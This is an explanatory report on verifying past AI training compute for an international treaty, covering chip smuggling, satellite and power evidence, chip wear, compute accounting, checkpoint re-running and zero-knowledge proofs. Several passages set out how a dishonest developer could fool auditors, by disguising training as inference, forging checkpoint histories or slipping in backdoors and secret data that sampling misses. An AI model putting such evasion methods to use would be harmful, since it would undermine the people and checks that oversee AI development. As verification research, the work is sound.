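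Trade records offer a partial check. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 per H100, the price implied by one of the cases on Epoch AI's list, that would buy about 540 chips, less than a thousandth of 660,000. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips explicitly named in the documents. Its figure of $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports comes from press reports, so it does not independently confirm Epoch AI's largest cases. The trade records are good evidence that the smuggling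 routes exist, but they don't show whether the total is closer to 290,000 or 1.6 million.

By Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips could make up anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three-fifths of China's AI compute. For a baseline declaration, the width of this interval matters more than the median estimate. The two ends differ by 1.31 million H100-equivalents, which could perform about 1.65 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, enough for 165 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. An auditor could reject a declaration of no smuggled chips, but would have no good grounds for preferring a declaration of 1.2 million to one of 400,000.

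### Buildings and electricity

Large numbers of chips need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, and then consults permits and company statements. Manufacturers' specifications relate the size and number of fans to the heat a cooling unit can remove, which gives an estimate of the power the computers can use:

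computing power (in watts) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit document. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

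Dividing the total power by the power needed per chip gives an estimate of the number of chips. In an example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows 1,500 watts for each H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment. At that rate, 100 megawatts would support about 67,000 chips, and an error of a factor of 1.4 either way would give a range of 48,000 to 93,000. The type of chip is often inferred too, from the opening date and the owner's known purchases.

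Old satellite images are especially valuable for reconstructing past computing. A government cannot alter a photograph that a foreign satellite took in 2024, and a series of photographs can show when a data center got its roof and cooling units. Those dates limit how long the chips inside can have been running.

However, on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious cooling fans outside. A state that wanted to hide a site could build it underground or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, pump the heat into a large body of water. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images,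 which would matter to a suspicious government that wanted to repeat the work.

Electricity records are better evidence than buildings of how much the owner used the chips. Wasil and colleagues propose estimating the number of operations from the energy delivered to a data centre, but warn that this may detect only large violations. The auditor would multiply the energy by the number of operations the chips perform per unit of energy, which varies. Baker and colleagues explain that a chip also uses power to move data and loses some through leakage, and that its power use rises faster than its speed. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. A very low electricity bill would therefore be strong evidence that the chips were idle, but a high one would be much weaker evidence of how much arithmetic they did.

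Electricity bills are useful evidence because the utility, a separate company, usually keeps a copy. A data centre with its own power plant lacks that safeguard. Like electricity use, heat is poor evidence of what a data centre's computers are used for. For example, SatVu, which sells thermal images taken from space, released one that it says reveals activity inside a bitcoin mining company's large data centre in Rockdale, Texas.

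### Wear on the chips

Chips age as they work, so their wear might record past use, as neutron damage in graphite does. Voltage gradually changes a transistor's insulating layer, and the transistor then needs a higher voltage to switch and becomes slightly slower. But according to IEEE Spectrum's *Transistor Aging*, microprocessors have no convenient gauge of this wear, so researchers have to infer it from side effects.

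Some researchers want to catch dealers who sell used chips as new. Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020), in *Silicon Dating*, read the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in a microcontroller's memory when it is switched on. If a program keeps a one in a memory cell for months, the cell becomes more likely to start as a zero. The test correctly classified 84% of chips with the equivalent of five years' wear, or 92% if the researchers knew something about the software. With five months' wear, the figures were 73% and 83%. Most of the measurable change came in the first three to four months, so the method is poorly suited to measuring a long working life. A cell that spends equal time holding ones and zeros shows no shift, however long it has been in use.

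In *Ageing Analysis of Embedded SRAM on a Large-Scale Testbed Using Machine Learning*, Lanzieri, Kietzmann and colleagues (2023) estimated how long each of 154 microcontroller boards had been used, with a mean error of 24%. The boards had between two and 18 months of use, but this was the time for which people had booked them, and the researchers did not know how hard each board had worked.

A measurement from when the chip was new also helps. In *Switching Frequency as FPGA Monitor*, Lanzieri, Butkowski and colleagues (2024) tracked 298 FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure, at a particle accelerator. The median slowdown over 280 days was 0.064%. Some circuits became faster, possibly because transistors partly recover when the stress on them falls. One replacement device, previously used elsewhere, ran 11% slower than the device it replaced. That difference is about 175 times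 the median slowdown, so an inspector without a starting measurement could easily mistake ordinary variation between chips for the effects of years of use.

*Pentimento* (Drewes, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) is probably the closest anyone has come to reading a chip's past work. It showed that someone who rents an FPGA from a cloud company can recover data left by the previous customer, even after the company has wiped the device. The attacker must know the physical layout of the earlier design, and the data must have stayed on the same wires long enough to leave a mark. The attack recovers stored values but does not count the calculations a chip has done.

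Nobody appears to have used wear on a GPU or other AI accelerator to determine how much work it has done, or what type. Research on ageing in AI hardware has other aims. *Building Reliable Arithmetic Multipliers Under NBTI Aging and Process Variations* (2026) addresses how to prevent errors in the multiplying circuits that such chips contain, and *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the effects of ageing and how to reduce them. Wear is unavoidable, but it partly fades, and no study has shown that it scales usefully with past AI computing. The operator can also scrap the worn chips. Software readings are no substitute, because current GPUs provide only limited trustworthy data about their own use, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026).

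### Adding up the compute

Without a gauge on the chip, the auditor has to calculate the total. Suppose inspectors know that an operator had 100,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and ran them for a full year:

10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds = 3.15 × 10²⁷ FLOP

This is the total at 100% utilisation. At 30% it falls to about 0.95 × 10²⁷, at 40% to 1.26 × 10²⁷ and at 50% to 1.58 × 10²⁷. The difference between 30% and 50% is 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough to hide six training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or 630 runs at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴. This example assumes that the auditor knows the exact number of chips and the running time, which would seldom be true in practice.

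In one version of compute accounting, which sets the declared uses against such a total, Baker and colleagues assume that the declared work ran efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

If the operator in the example declares 10²⁷ FLOP and the auditor assumes 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for 556 million of the year's 876 million chip-hours. The remaining 320 million could have produced another 5.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the operator's software was mediocre and achieved only 32% utilisation, the same declaration accounts for the entire year. An auditor who assumes high utilisation leaves less room for cheating but will also suspect more honest operators. Baker and colleagues describe two other versions, but both depend on sensor readings taken while the chips were running, which auditors of earlier years are unlikely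 to have.

Even an exact count of operations would not show how much training a developer did, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. Recomputation may account for the difference, but a dishonest developer could also use it as an excuse to hide 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, five times the draft treaty's ceiling. Baker and colleagues would limit how many physical operations a developer may claim for each useful one. To set that limit fairly for an old training run, an auditor would need to know how the training code worked.

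### Training, inference and everything else

Developers use the same chips for training, experiments and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates their total compute across all three uses. An auditor who has only this total cannot tell how much compute went to each use, just as inspectors who know only a reactor's neutron fluence cannot tell whether the neutrons made plutonium or tritium.

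Scher and Thiergart think it is hard to tell training from inference at the chip level, because both consist of basic arithmetic. They suggest that a state could disguise training as inference by making it perhaps 20% slower, and that it could tolerate the slowdown. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from the research group behind the draft treaty, lists power draw and bandwidth among the signs that could help classify workloads, but somebody would have to record these while the chips were running. *Open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a forum post, proposes that public computing clusters start publishing measurements to help develop a way to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work.

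The total still sets an upper limit on the size of any training run. A cluster that could have performed at most 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP did not train a model that required 10²⁸. Purchase records for network equipment might also help auditors rule out large training runs at some sites in the past, because such runs normally need fast links between thousands of chips, whereas efficient inference needs only a few dozen to a few hundred linked chips. Scher and Thiergart propose restricting these links in future, but nobody seems to have tested whether purchase records can help audit past training. Better methods of training across separate sites would also make this evidence less reliable.

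An upper limit is less useful when most of the computing was legitimate. If an operator attributes 10²⁷ FLOP to inference, a 10% exaggeration could hide a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Customer bills and internet traffic could help check claims about inference sold to outsiders, but they would help much less with a government's own use.

### Copied models and better algorithms

A country that has produced 77 kg of plutonium cannot have 100 kg unless it obtained some from elsewhere. AI models are different because their weights are files that anyone with access can copy. A government might steal or download a model without training it, so its past compute does not limit its present capability the way past production limits a plutonium stockpile.

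Algorithms also improve, and Scher and Thiergart expect dangerous training runs to need less and less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, a hidden cluster that needs a year to train one dangerous model today could train eight a year three years from now, while a hidden 4 kg of plutonium would still be enough for only one weapon. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that algorithmic progress may be rapid and still think verification can work, but their approach relies mainly on controlling chips and monitoring their future use.

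The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) argues that compute remains a good target for verification because the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of it, with training requirements doubling roughly every six months over the previous decade. Running a copied model also takes chips, and a government that wants to run thousands of copies needs a great many. This is a stronger reason to count chips, including those that have never trained anything, than to reconstruct every past training run. But past totals can still help test a developer's honesty. If the declared work accounts for only half of the compute the chips could plausibly have supplied, inspectors have good reason to ask how the rest was used.

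## What logs, checkpoints and prepared records can prove

Chip counts and electricity bills put an upper bound on how much training a developer could have done, but an auditor needs the developer's own records to learn what the chips did. Nuclear archaeologists have tried working mainly from documents at Norway's two-megawatt JEEP II reactor, which ran from 1966 to 2018. Reistad and colleagues believe this was the first such effort.

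Throughout the reactor's life, operators recorded its state by hand at least once an hour, and all their logbooks survive. Up to 11 machines also plotted sensor readings on rolls of paper, using about 700 metres in a typical year, until digital recorders replaced them. The team went through the archive in July 2021 with a staff member who had long experience running the reactor. They write that they would have struggled to understand some entries without that help.

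As a test, researchers reconstructed one week of a reactor's operation in early 2010 from two kinds of sensor. Ionisation chambers around the reactor tank produce a current that rises with the rate of fission, and thermometers measure how much the water warms as it passes through the core (6.15 °C at full power). The chamber readings survived in a computer file with an entry every 20 seconds, and the temperatures survived on a paper roll. The records for 6 February show six shutdowns in 24 hours. Over the week the reactor ran at 66.9% of its capacity and released 9.36 megawatt-days of energy, which in a production reactor would correspond to about 9 grams of plutonium. Because the file and the roll recorded different physical quantities, a forger would have had to change both so that they still matched.

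Only about 75 of the archive's paper rolls remain, all from 2008 to 2013, on shelves labeled for disposal after five years. To guard against later tampering, the team published a hash of the 2010 computer file, a short string calculated from the file that changes completely if anyone alters it. The published hash, known as a commitment, lets outsiders check that nobody has changed the file since July 2021, but not whether anyone changed it in the eleven years before that. Reistad and colleagues expect that inspectors with reasonable doubts about a reactor's documents would go back to sampling its structure, an option that auditors of AI training lack.

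### What a training run leaves behind

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces that AI systems leave for criminal investigators. For training, these include checkpoints (saved copies of the model's weights), settings, performance measurements, code and, if the developer rented the hardware, contracts, payments and usage logs. The catalogue does not name the logs of schedulers, the programs that assign jobs to chips. These may be the most useful records for a compute audit because they can show which job ran on which chips and for how long.

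| Record | What it can show | Who could alter or delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Which jobs ran, where and when | The data centre's operator |
| Checkpoints and final weights | The state of the model at each point | The developer, or a company that stores the files |
| Code, settings and version history | How the developer trained the model | The developer, though a hosting company may have a copy |
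| Rental contracts, usage logs and bills | How much computing a customer bought | The cloud company and the customer, each for its own copy |
| Backups | Earlier versions of the other records | The operator, or an outside backup company |

A developer that owns its data centre controls nearly everything in the table, and Fetter thought anyone could alter computer files of this kind undetected. Renting makes changes easier to detect because the cloud company keeps its own records, but it helps less if a government can order both companies to make the same change.

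Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents, such as audit results and version histories, which established methods can handle, and to examine the model itself last. They do not study deletion, but warn that someone may have deliberately destroyed any of these traces. They tested the catalogue on one case, the official investigation of a crash involving an Uber self-driving car. None of the 30 items they found there came from model training, so the part of the catalogue that covers training remains untested.

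### Re-running parts of a training run

Surviving files are much better evidence if an auditor can show that the training they describe produces the finished model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that developers keep a training transcript for this purpose, with the data in the order of use, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed and tested ways to check such a transcript. Both papers build on "proof of learning", a 2021 method for settling who owns a model.

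A check would go like this:

1. The developer brings the transcript to a small cluster of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.
2. The auditor confirms that the starting weights came from an agreed random procedure, so that the developer cannot have begun with a secretly trained model.
3. The auditor picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, loads the earlier one of each pair, and repeats the training between them with the stated data and settings.
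4. The auditor compares the result with the later checkpoint.

Small hardware differences mean that the two will rarely match exactly, so the auditor accepts a small relative error:

error = distance between the recomputed and reported weights ÷ average distance the weights moved in that segment

Because re-running training takes so much compute, Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less and that an auditor can apply to every segment. A language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than text it has never seen, and this advantage is usually greatest at the next checkpoint. If a developer invents a checkpoint, the advantage is missing. The team trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and saved 18 checkpoints along the way. Testing 1% of the data was enough to see the pattern, and took an estimated 1.3% of the compute used for training.

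The tests caught a transcript that joined two different training runs, because the weights jumped at the join and the model showed no sign of having memorized the earlier data. Blending the two sets of weights gradually hid the jump, but the blended checkpoints failed the memory test. The tests also detected segments where the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data. The memory test missed secret extra data even when it added 50% to a segment, because an auditor cannot test for data nobody has disclosed. But the extra training moved the weights unusually far, which would give the auditor a reason to re-run that segment.

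Some forgeries would still succeed. A developer could add a modest amount of secret data to a few segments, or make small changes to the weights that insert a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers). The developer might also disguise larger changes by reporting a false learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model learns from its own attempts and nobody can fix that data in advance. The largest model in the experiments had one billion parameters.

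Old training runs are harder to check than new ones. A dishonest developer might work backwards from a finished model to construct a false training history. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues propose that developers calculate the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that changing a single item changes both. But developers have to do this before training starts. If a run ended before anyone planned an audit, the auditor can still re-run segments, but has a weaker defence against an invented history.

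### How many segments to check

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false, and re-running a false segment always exposes it. The chance that k random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 26%, and the auditor needs about 3,000 checks to reach 95%. The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so sampling is attractive for very long runs. In a run with 30,000 segments, re-running 300 takes 1% of the original computing.

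However, the developer would have to keep about 30,000 checkpoints. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, estimate that one copy of the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes. Thirty thousand copies would take up about 24 petabytes, before counting the extra numbers that a program needs to resume training exactly. Researchers in this field also find such files awkward to share. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a system for checking outsourced fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Its public archive lists 172 large checkpoint and state files but does not include them, so outsiders can recheck the recorded decisions but cannot repeat every audit.

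A developer who knew in advance which segments an auditor would check could falsify the others. In *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training done by an outside provider, the random draw happens only after the provider has committed to the final model and the evidence.

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but they cannot test whether it is complete. If a developer hands over an honest transcript for one model and never mentions another, no segment in the transcript is false, so f is zero and the auditor will find no false segments however many they check.

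### Finding a run that nobody declared

To find an omitted run, inspectors need evidence that forms whether or not the developer declares the run. Shavit suggests weight snapshots. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the part of the model in its memory and store a hash of that copy where the owner could not change it. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips and ask for a transcript that accounts for each hash. A hash without a matching transcript would expose an undeclared run.

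If an owner has 100,000 H100s and each saves a snapshot every ten days on average, Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is harder to enforce. Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine about 3,000 chips a year for a run somewhat above that size and about 13,000 for one somewhat below it.

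The scheme depends on a reliable list of chips, since inspectors cannot sample a chip they don't know about. Chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this from AI training, so owners would have to exempt some chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 might never support the necessary security features. Scher and Thiergart rate on-chip weight logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away.

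Snapshots also need protection when the chip makes them. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) examines training records in a hash chain, where each hash also covers the one before it. Such a chain and an exact re-run can together show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that the claimed training produced it or that the logging program recorded accurately. Shavit therefore also wants inspectors to physically examine the chips for tampering.

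Auditors could use recorded network traffic to check chips that have no trustworthy logging. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that the declared work accounts for this traffic. Someone running a secret training job would have to explain the traffic that brought in its data and carried out the finished model.

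Both methods record only what happens after someone switches them on, so a gateway installed in 2027 has no record of a model's training in 2026. If the developer still has the model, its weights might appear in later snapshots or traffic, but they would not show when or where the training took place.

### Readiness, cost and secrecy

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work alone. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The technical layers will probably remain open to circumvention until much more research is done. The human layers need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against loyal staff or good liars. They have an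 advantage for auditing past training, because an engineer can describe a run that took place years before anyone installed a sensor.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya, develops the network taps into a full system for rival states. Simple devices would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the other side. The operator would keep the underlying data and might later have to produce randomly chosen parts of it inside a sealed room at the data centre. There, at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, would repeat the work and have to reach the same result before releasing a verdict.

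Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready to install within weeks or months. Nobody has yet built the complete system or tested it against a determined attacker. Training is harder to cover than inference because the chips exchange huge volumes of data over internal links. A hash mismatch may be caused by cheating, faulty software or a single bit flipped by a cosmic ray, so both sides would need an agreed way to investigate.

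Secrecy is a problem for every method that involves re-running. The current version of *ReplayAudit* shows the auditor the checkpoints and data batches for each segment it checks. A trusted cluster would limit the exposure, but rival governments would first have to build one that both trust.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the technique is already useful on a small scale. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a 13-billion-parameter model. If all the proofs succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the answers broke the rules. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove because it takes a long time, each step depends on earlier ones, and the process often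 involves randomness.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost about 500,000 times. They hope to avoid this by running the training normally, committing to intermediate results along the way, and proving only a random sample of the arithmetic. By the same sampling formula, if an error affects 1% of the entries in a result, checking 4,605 random entries leaves about one chance in 10²⁰ of missing it. They estimate that the developer's costs would rise by 2 to 10%, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly repeatable results.

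In June 2026 they expected a working proof of concept in about 36 months, but they list 13 unsolved problems. The most serious is that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a model with even a million parameters. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and models that use only part of their network for each piece of text, both of which are increasingly important in the most advanced systems. *Training Witnesses* (2026) aims for a record that an auditor can check with substantially less work than repeating the run, but it does not demonstrate that its record achieves this.

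### Found and prepared evidence

Some of these designs have little to do with archaeology. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check individual training steps during the run, much as a nuclear inspector watches a working plant. Network taps are also closer to ongoing safeguards, because inspectors decide beforehand what to record and then guard the equipment.

A transcript that a developer keeps on its own initiative is more like the JEEP II logbooks. Inspectors later use it to test a declaration about a period they did not observe. They do the same reconstruction work even if the developer prepared the transcript with an audit in mind. It seems reasonable to call this archaeology, as long as nobody assumes that an uncooperative developer would leave records as careful as a cooperative one's.

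Reistad and colleagues ask why a government would forge operating records when it could claim they had been lost. Developers could say the same of old checkpoints, which they had good reason to delete to save space. But once an agreement requires developers to keep certain files, losing them is itself a violation, and inspectors no longer have to prove what was in them.

Developers could start preparing now. Shavit suggests that they publish hashes of the transcripts of their large training runs, but acknowledges that this would not prove they had trained nothing else. To make a later re-run possible, they would need to keep the data order, random seeds, code and a selection of full checkpoints. For exact repetition, Cankaya adds the chip type, software versions, batch sizes and how the work was divided among the chips. Software can automate some of this record-keeping. The *AIBoMGen* (2026)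 prototype, for example, records signed hashes during training, but it handles only simple prediction tasks on tables and images.

For runs that are already over, developers could hash whatever records survive, as the Norwegian team did, to at least prevent further changes. Scheduler logs for the whole cluster are worth hashing too, because they cover jobs that a developer might later leave out of a declaration. If a developer gave an outside body a hash of the log every day, the developer could not secretly remove a training run years later. It would have to falsify the log on the day of the run, before knowing what other evidence inspectors would compare it with.
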